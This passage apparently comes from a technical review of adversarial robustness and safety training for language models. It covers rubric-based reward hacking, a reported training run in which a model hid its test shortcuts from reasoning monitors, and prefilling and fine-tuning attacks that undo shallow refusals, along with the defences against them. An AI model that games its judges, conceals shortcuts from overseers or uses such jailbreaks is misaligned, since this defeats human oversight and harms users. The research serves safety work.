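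| Images and limit on changes | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, overall distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best accuracy under attack on the main CIFAR-10 test has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 75%, even though the test has become harder. On ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on multi-step attacks, the best model now classifies 62% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, including about 18% of all images that it would classify correctly without the attack. Progress on this benchmark seems to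 have slowed, as the newest model on the lists dates from 2024.

The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points, and the other two hardly changed.

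The task with strong and weak clues suggests why accuracy falls. An attacker can't fool a network by altering weak clues it doesn't use, but without those clues the network classifies ordinary images less accurately. For a model that refuses requests, the corresponding problem would be over-refusal.

Larger models tend to be more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models of many sizes and fitted the formula

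attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The formula gives about 47% for a model with 10 million parameters and about 21% for one with a billion, a drop of 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The pattern was similar across training methods. However, the rate is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions. None of these searches for the most damaging change to a particular image, so the formula does not show how large models would do under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues found, on much smaller networks, that size helps against PGD only in combination with adversarial training.

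### What is different about refusals

Image researchers can define the set of allowed attacks in one line, and they choose it so that the correct label stays the same. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each colour value changes by 8 out of 255, so scoring the classifier's answer requires no judgment. Harmful requests have no agreed boundary, and no limit on the number of changed words would cover every jailbreak. Such a limit would not keep the correct response fixed either, because changing a single word can make a harmful request harmless.

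A developer who trains a model to refuse therefore has to approximate both the worst attack and the correct label. Training image classifiers also requires approximating the worst attack, but within a defined set. For refusals, the label usually comes from a judge with the blind spots that Yang and colleagues and others have measured. In label leaking and gradient masking, the error was in the attack, and researchers could expose it with a better attack because they knew the correct labels. If a model learns to produce harmful answers that the judge scores as safe, a better attack scored by the same judge will not reveal them.

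Refusal training, including adversarial training of language models, has one advantage over image classification, which is that a language model can decline a request it can't classify, though this also turns away some legitimate users. The image classifiers here have to label every picture, even one they can't reliably recognize.

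## Language models trained on detailed rubrics

Developers already train language models on detailed scores from judges, mostly for tasks other than refusing. A program can check a calculation or run a piece of code but can't check a page of medical advice, so developers write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a given question should contain, and have a judge mark each item. A rubric divides the quality of an answer into parts, much as a fine-grained harm metric divides its harmfulness. Researchers have found that the scores often diverge from independent assessments of the same answers as training continues.

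### From checklist to reward

Each item on the checklist is a criterion with a weight w. The judge sets s to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This is essentially the weighted sum in JADES and LEAK, except that the model is trained to increase it. A rubric can also list faults, and the model earns points by avoiding them.

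Most of the experiments use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Even a bad answer becomes more likely if it scores better than the rest of its group.

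Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when the baby needs emergency care, 2 for explaining how to take its temperature, 2 for advice on fluids and 1 for listing common causes. An answer that covers everything except emergency care earns (2 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.5, the same reward as an answer that gives only the emergency advice. A model that can't reliably recognize an emergency but can always write about fluids will learn to earn the easier points first.

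### Requiring criteria jointly

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum for this and proposes a method called ProRubric, which puts related criteria into groups. A group earns its combined weight W only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

R = Σ (W × product of all s in the group) / Σ W

In the fever example, one group could contain the emergency and temperature advice (7 points) and another the fluids and causes (3 points). The table also shows the reward if all four criteria form a single group.

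| What the answer contains | Weighted sum | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All except emergency care | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Emergency care only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency care and temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Grouping also changes the relative value of improvements. Suppose the model gives emergency advice in 10% of its answers and temperature advice in 90%, independently. Under the weighted sum, a small increase in the frequency of temperature advice is worth 40% as much as the same increase for emergency advice (2 points against 5). When the two criteria share a group, each increase is worth 7 points times the probability that the other criterion is met. That is 0.7 for temperature advice and 6.3 for emergency advice, so the increase in temperature advice is worth only 11% as much.

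*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using two scores from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. Coverage uses criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the ones in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that practising clinicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another language model assigned both scores.

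| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

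Answers that were 42% shorter scored little better on appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss. The training data don't seem to explain it either, because the same model's appropriateness rose to 66.3 when it learned by imitating example answers from the dataset, without any reward.

Strict all-or-nothing scoring was not essential. Partial credit for each group gave a score of 36.3, and having the judge read the whole checklist and return one score did as well as ProRubric. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. But even ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so the model can gain points by adding material, and the model's answers became about three times as long. The untrained model's high score also came partly from cautious answers that left most of the specific criteria unmet.

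A developer can check for this weakness before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is less than the change a harmless paraphrase caused (about one point).

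### Credit for missing content

Rubric rewards depend on whether the judge marks the criteria correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak but cheap, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models from different companies that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

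Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They called the share of this new credit that all three stronger judges rejected the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
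| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the model seemed to be learning was not real. These rates are conservative because one vote in favour was enough to count a credit as correct. The pattern was the same when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

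The weak judge had looked much better in an ordinary accuracy check. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. That figure is not directly comparable to the exploitation rate, because it is a share of all criteria, while the exploitation rate is a share of new credits. But training favours answers that the judge overrates, so its errors can make up a growing share of the apparent progress. Similarly, the 98.5% agreement between JADES and human labellers may not hold for models trained against JADES, because it was measured on answers from models that had not been.

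Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some. In another 34.6%, the judge inferred something not stated in the answer. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related claim or topic instead of the specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

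Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges give credit for a criterion when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and had a language model delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

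A single error of this kind can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers to the fever question score 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, but the judge wrongly credited the top answer with giving emergency advice. That answer is 0.25 above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes it more likely. With the correct reward of 0.5, it would have been 0.125 below an average of 0.625, and training would have made it less likely.

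As a remedy, Fan and Yoon had the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three became the criterion's score. This and several other changes, including rubrics that evolved during training, raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

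### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers if the rubric left out something important. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. When the three leading models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

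They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubrics barely covered these faults. Criteria that reward an answer for including something accounted for 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something accounted for only 8.6%. Listing the facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

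Mahmoud and colleagues pointed out that this evidence is only a correlation, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the explanation. It found the same reversal but recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness by grouping the existing criteria, without adding any of the missing ones. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a particular fault, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses fill in omissions, but removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

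The two explanations are compatible, because in a weighted sum the model could also offset a penalty for a missing fault with points from elsewhere. But in science, grouping the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points on its own, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5. The way the reward combines the criteria seems to matter more in medicine, and their wording seems to matter more in science.

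Training on a weighted sum does not always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in almost every comparison, though the paper does not establish why the results for writing differed.

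Developers can also search for a rubric's gaps before training, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do with their RubricArmor method. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and an independent judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses points. In one example, the rubric required only the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia received full marks. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the better of two answers scored higher under the rubrics 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% under rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the model critiqued ordinary answers instead of trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%.

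This resembles adversarial training, with the rubric in place of the classifier. It has the same limit, because it repairs only the gaps the attacking model finds, and a model in training may find others.

### Scores that rise and then fall

The damage often begins only after a period of real improvement. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on questions from a different collection and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so developers don't usually use such a model to score every answer in training.

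In medicine, both scores rose at first. The independent score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The independent score fell more steeply in science, from 67.5% to about 46%. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the maximum length.

A judge that is too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a curve up or down without bending it. The independent judge could still make errors that vary with the model's style. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers themselves, and the empty templates support their interpretation.

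Researchers call it over-optimization when a proxy score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has begun to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models that learn to give an answer a single overall score. Dividing the score into explicit criteria makes it easier to see what the model is being rewarded for, but over-optimization still occurs.

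### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues suspected that the model exploits a rubric so effectively because the rubric never changes. If "well organized" earns points at every step, a template that satisfies it earns points on every question. Their remedy, rubric dropout, randomly removes 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

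The table shows the independent score for the 8-billion-parameter model, at its peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late science score by up to 7 points. In medicine, the largest gain was 3 points, for a smaller model. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores and did not prevent the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Each result comes from a single training run, so the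 smaller differences may be due to chance.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout. Early stopping had also worked well for image classifiers. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising.

A developer could pay for occasional checks by a stronger judge or use a cheaper signal that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which requires no outside judge. They measured how much adding the rubric to the question raised the model's probability of producing an answer. This increase was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

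Dropout may work by adding noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion. Suppose an answer beats its group's average by d₁ points on the first criterion, d₂ on the second and so on. If the algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f, the variance of the answer's total lead is

f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

When f = 0.5, two answers to the fever question can each lead by 5 points but differ in variance. If one answer's whole lead comes from the emergency criterion, the variance is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. If the other's lead consists of 2, 2 and 1 points on the other three criteria, the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 4 + 1) = 2.25. The noisier lead is harder to learn from, which hinders a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion, but it would also hinder learning the emergency advice, the most important part of the answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues present the formula as an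 intuition, not an established mechanism.

Dropout works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the independent score in both subjects and at all three model sizes they tested.

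### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The previous experiments rewarded desirable content, whereas Google has described a training run that penalized undesirable behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. In Google's run, which was small and did not feed into any released model, the penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

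Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

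If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while the behaviour got worse.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has made a similar mistake at least twice. One case affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

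### How a harm metric differs

The medical and science rubrics mostly reward a response for including content, while a harm metric such as StrongREJECT or LEAK penalizes it. If the reward for a harmful request is 1 − S, where S is the harm score, a model can earn the full reward of 1 with a blanket refusal, without exploiting any mistakes in the judge. A medical rubric has no comparably easy answer, so training gives a model that can't meet the criteria an incentive to exploit such mistakes.

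The reward then does not discourage blanket refusal. Once every answer in a GRPO group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and provide no learning signal. The likely failure on requests the model recognizes is therefore over-refusal.

The judges' errors would also have different consequences. In the dropout experiments, the training judge often credited content that the stronger judge could not find. The reverse error, failing to credit content that the stronger judge did find, occurred on at most 3.1% of criteria. A harm judge with the same tendency would penalize some harmless answers and overlook few harmful ones, which is encouraging for safety but less so for usefulness. However, the models in those experiments had no reason to hide content from the judge. Training on 1 − S would reward a model for hiding harmful content, for example with the educational framing that got past LlamaGuard.

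Requiring every component in a group is a strict rule for a medical answer, which must contain all of them, but a lenient one for a harm metric. If an answer counted as harmful only when it contained every component, a model could earn the full reward by withholding the least important one. That would be enough only if the attacker could not find the missing component elsewhere. A strict harm metric would penalize an answer that contains any component, but it would give the same reward for leaking one component as for leaking all of them, so training would lose the step-by-step signal that makes a graded metric useful.

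Developers can discourage blanket refusal by also rewarding useful answers, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards. But a model can then make up for a leaked component with points for helpfulness, as with the medical rubrics. The judge may also reward unhelpful answers. In Fan and Yoon's stent example, it gave full credit to a cautious reply that didn't answer the patient's question.

None of these experiments included an attacker. The test questions were new to the model, but nobody had written them to make it fail. A model that scores well on its training rubric can therefore give worse answers even to ordinary questions. How well a refusal holds up against an attacker also depends on what the model has learned to recognize as a harmful request, which scoring its answers does not measure.

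## Refusals that rest on the first words of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the answer so far. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

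P(answer) = P(token₁ | request) × P(token₂ | request, token₁) × P(token₃ | request, token₁, token₂) × …

Refusal training can make this product tiny by changing only the first factor. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 80% of the time and, once it has started, finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If training lowers the 80% to 0.1%, the probability falls to 0.0009, but anyone who can get the model past its first word will still receive the full answer 90% of the time.

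Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Other researchers had noticed similar patterns, but most later work starts from this study.

### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, which was also trained to refuse. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set. They fed these answers to both versions of each model and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position.

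Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ P_chat(v) × log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. At the first position, the chat version gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base version gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.2) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.8), or about 1.34. If, at a later position, the chat version gives them 0.5 and 0.5 and the base version gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only 0.005.

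In both models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later.

The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues made the base versions start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, even though neither base version had been trained to refuse. Ordinary text rarely follows such an apology with the thing the writer has just declined to provide, so a model trained only to continue text can complete a refusal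 that has been started for it.

The chat version of Llama can also finish a harmful answer that has been started for it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of one, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. This attack, called prefilling, requires control over how the answer begins, which open models and some commercial interfaces provide. Other attacks can get a similar result through the request alone, by searching for wording that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing.

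Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can also undo a shallow refusal. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat version's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens. After a full run of harmful fine-tuning, the rate was 4.6% with the limits and 88.9% without them. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curves because it shows that protecting the opening tokens helps preserve the refusal.

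### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggested that refusals rest on the first words of an answer because people who write example answers for training don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores answers that the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. Something similar happened in catastrophic overfitting, where image classifiers trained with weak attacks became robust only to the changes they had seen.

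Bach and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, which determine how much each token in a training example changes the model. They argue that early tokens have a stronger effect because each is part of the context for every later one, so the parameters that affect it receive corrections from many parts of the answer. They also argue that a late token contributes only its own correction, and that the longer context this correction passes through dilutes it.

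Their main evidence is a count of tokens to which the base version gives a higher probability than the chat version does. After harmful openings, they found about 45 such tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts alone do not prove that training was incomplete, because each version's probabilities add up to 1, so some tokens of this kind must exist wherever the two versions differ. In a more direct test, they penalized these tokens while the model was writing, and the success rate of attacks that supplied four harmful tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

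*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different explanation. A language model tends to continue whatever it has started, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Training corrects the model in proportion to how wrong it was. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push to raise that token's score is 1 − p. For the first word of a refusal, p might be 0.02, so the push is 0.98. By the tenth word, the base model can already guess how the sentence continues, and if p is 0.95, the push is only 0.05.

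Lyu and colleagues proved that under this condition, training hardly changes the later tokens. The proof covers imitation of example answers and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It assumes that p gets close to 1, but in their measurements p rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off well below 1. They consider values around 0.5 high for open-ended text, where many wordings are equally good, but a push of 0.5 is not negligible. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the theorem, in which training changes the later tokens less than the first few but still changes them.

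On both accounts, the training signal is strongest at the start, later tokens stay close to the base version, and no standard training method would fix this. They differ on whether the model learns little from a late token because the token is late or because it is predictable. Training on late tokens that the model gives low probability, such as a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, can help separate the two explanations. If lateness were the main obstacle, this training should have little effect. In practice it works well, which seems to favour predictability as the main cause.

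### Answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues tried this remedy, now often called recovery training. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the Llama chat model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, the training text began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests, with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness.

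| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two attacks were absent from the training data, so these results show some generalization, though the optimized text still worked half as often as before. The model's answers to ordinary requests became only slightly worse, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe on Llama-3-8B and reduced the success rate of a ten-token opening from 81.5% to 0.6%.

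Lyu and colleagues then let the model begin a normal refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue from there. More than 75% of these attempts succeeded against the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The table compares three ways of training the Llama model further, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | At the start, 25 / 100 tokens | In the middle, 25 / 100 tokens |
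|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings also helped against harmful passages in the middle of an answer, but much less than against the openings themselves. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues borrowed the min-max idea from image classifiers. They tried 32 positions for each passage, picked the one from which the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. The low numbers for passages in the middle were measured with the same kind of attack used in training. The method also did well against attacks that change only the request, reducing the success rate of optimized text from 34.5% to 2.5%. But the 34.5% is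 for the original chat model, so it is unclear how much better the method is than ordinary recovery training against such attacks.

Models that reason before answering have the same weakness in their reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of reasoning from a much smaller and less safe model, and its share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. They then used reinforcement learning, starting some attempts with flawed reasoning that the model had to overrule to earn a high reward. The supplied reasoning was unsafe when the request was harmful and argued for a refusal when the request was harmless.

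Adding these flawed starts to the same reinforcement learning raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on direct requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and raised helpfulness on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests did not supply any reasoning, so what the model learned carried over to a different kind of attack. The gain in helpfulness probably depends on the harmless half of the flawed starts, since training a model only to turn towards refusals is unlikely to make it more helpful.

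### Checking the text during pretraining

Before a model can stop a harmful answer partway through, it may need to detect that the answer has become harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that models' internal activity often marks content as harmful while they are writing it, even if they failed to identify the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, and is clearest when researchers reinsert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When a model fails to stop, the signal is often present but does not trigger a refusal.

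Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, train this step during pretraining, when the model first learns from large amounts of text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, works as follows:

1. Divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words.
2. Have a small safety classifier label each passage, and insert the label after it.
3. If the label is "unsafe", add an end marker, so that the model learns to stop there.
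4. Use the same format when training the model to answer requests.

To compare this with other methods, the researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained a small model (135 million parameters) for each method. Each model was allowed to say what a drug does but had to refuse to say which drug would cause a given harm. One method filtered out every training text that went from a harm to a drug. When given the start of an answer, the filtered model still produced the forbidden information 30.6% of the time, because it had learned facts in the permitted direction and could reverse them. Adding safety reflections to the same filtered data lowered this to 7.6%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

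The other options did worse. When the harmful texts were rewritten as warnings, attacks still succeeded 43.0% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks but reduced accuracy on safe questions to 53.9%. Harm metrics that divide an answer into components have a similar problem, since a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing component from harmless information.

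The artificial world allows a clean comparison, but real harms are rarely so well defined, so Li and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Safety reflections again gave the lowest attack success rates. The model recognized 91.2% of unsafe answers with the full method, compared with 80.4% when reflections were added only after pretraining. It also raised more false alarms, with the share of its warnings that were correct falling from 97.8% to 94.9%.

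The reflections are hard to remove only while the developer controls the model. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the developer mixed in some original training examples and prompted the model to begin with a reflection. Attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time without those two measures, which a developer cannot enforce on an openly released model.

### Making the opening carry the decision

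*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the safety decision at the start. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. The training reward depends on whether that word matches the known type of conversation and whether a reply follows, so it needs no judge and doesn't measure how harmful the reply is.

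On five sets of attacks spread over several messages, the average share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. On one set absent from the training data, the share rose less, from 38.0% to 58.5%. Over-refusal also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. An early decision can therefore be much more robust than a memorized apology, but the model still has to judge the request correctly before it starts answering.

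### What a component score could add

A score such as JADES or LEAK covers the whole answer, so it can penalize a harmful component wherever it appears. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proved that the training signal at any position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm score of the finished answer. If the first few tokens already determine the score, later tokens receive no signal, even though the score covers them.

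The harmful goal described earlier has components A, B, C and D, weighted 0.15, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20. A model might refuse 99% of the time and, in the other 1%, always supply A, C and D and include B half of the time. Once it has started to comply, its expected score is 0.8, which rises to 1.0 if it includes B and falls to 0.6 if it doesn't. That difference gives training a signal that a bare verdict of "harmful" would not.

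The signal would still be very weak, because the model reaches B in only 1% of its answers. Young measures a position's influence by how much of the variance in the score it accounts for. Here that is about 0.0063 for the first token and 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 for the choice about B. With GRPO, 85% of groups of 16 answers would contain only refusals, and the model would learn nothing from them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes the same general point, that this kind of training can reinforce only what a model already produces.

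Training on a component score alone would therefore probably leave the later tokens almost unchanged in a model that already refuses immediately. This is an inference from Young's theorem and the studies of recovery training, none of which trained a model on component scores. The closest experiment is in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses a sentence-by-sentence judge to reward a model more for recognizing harm earlier in its reasoning.

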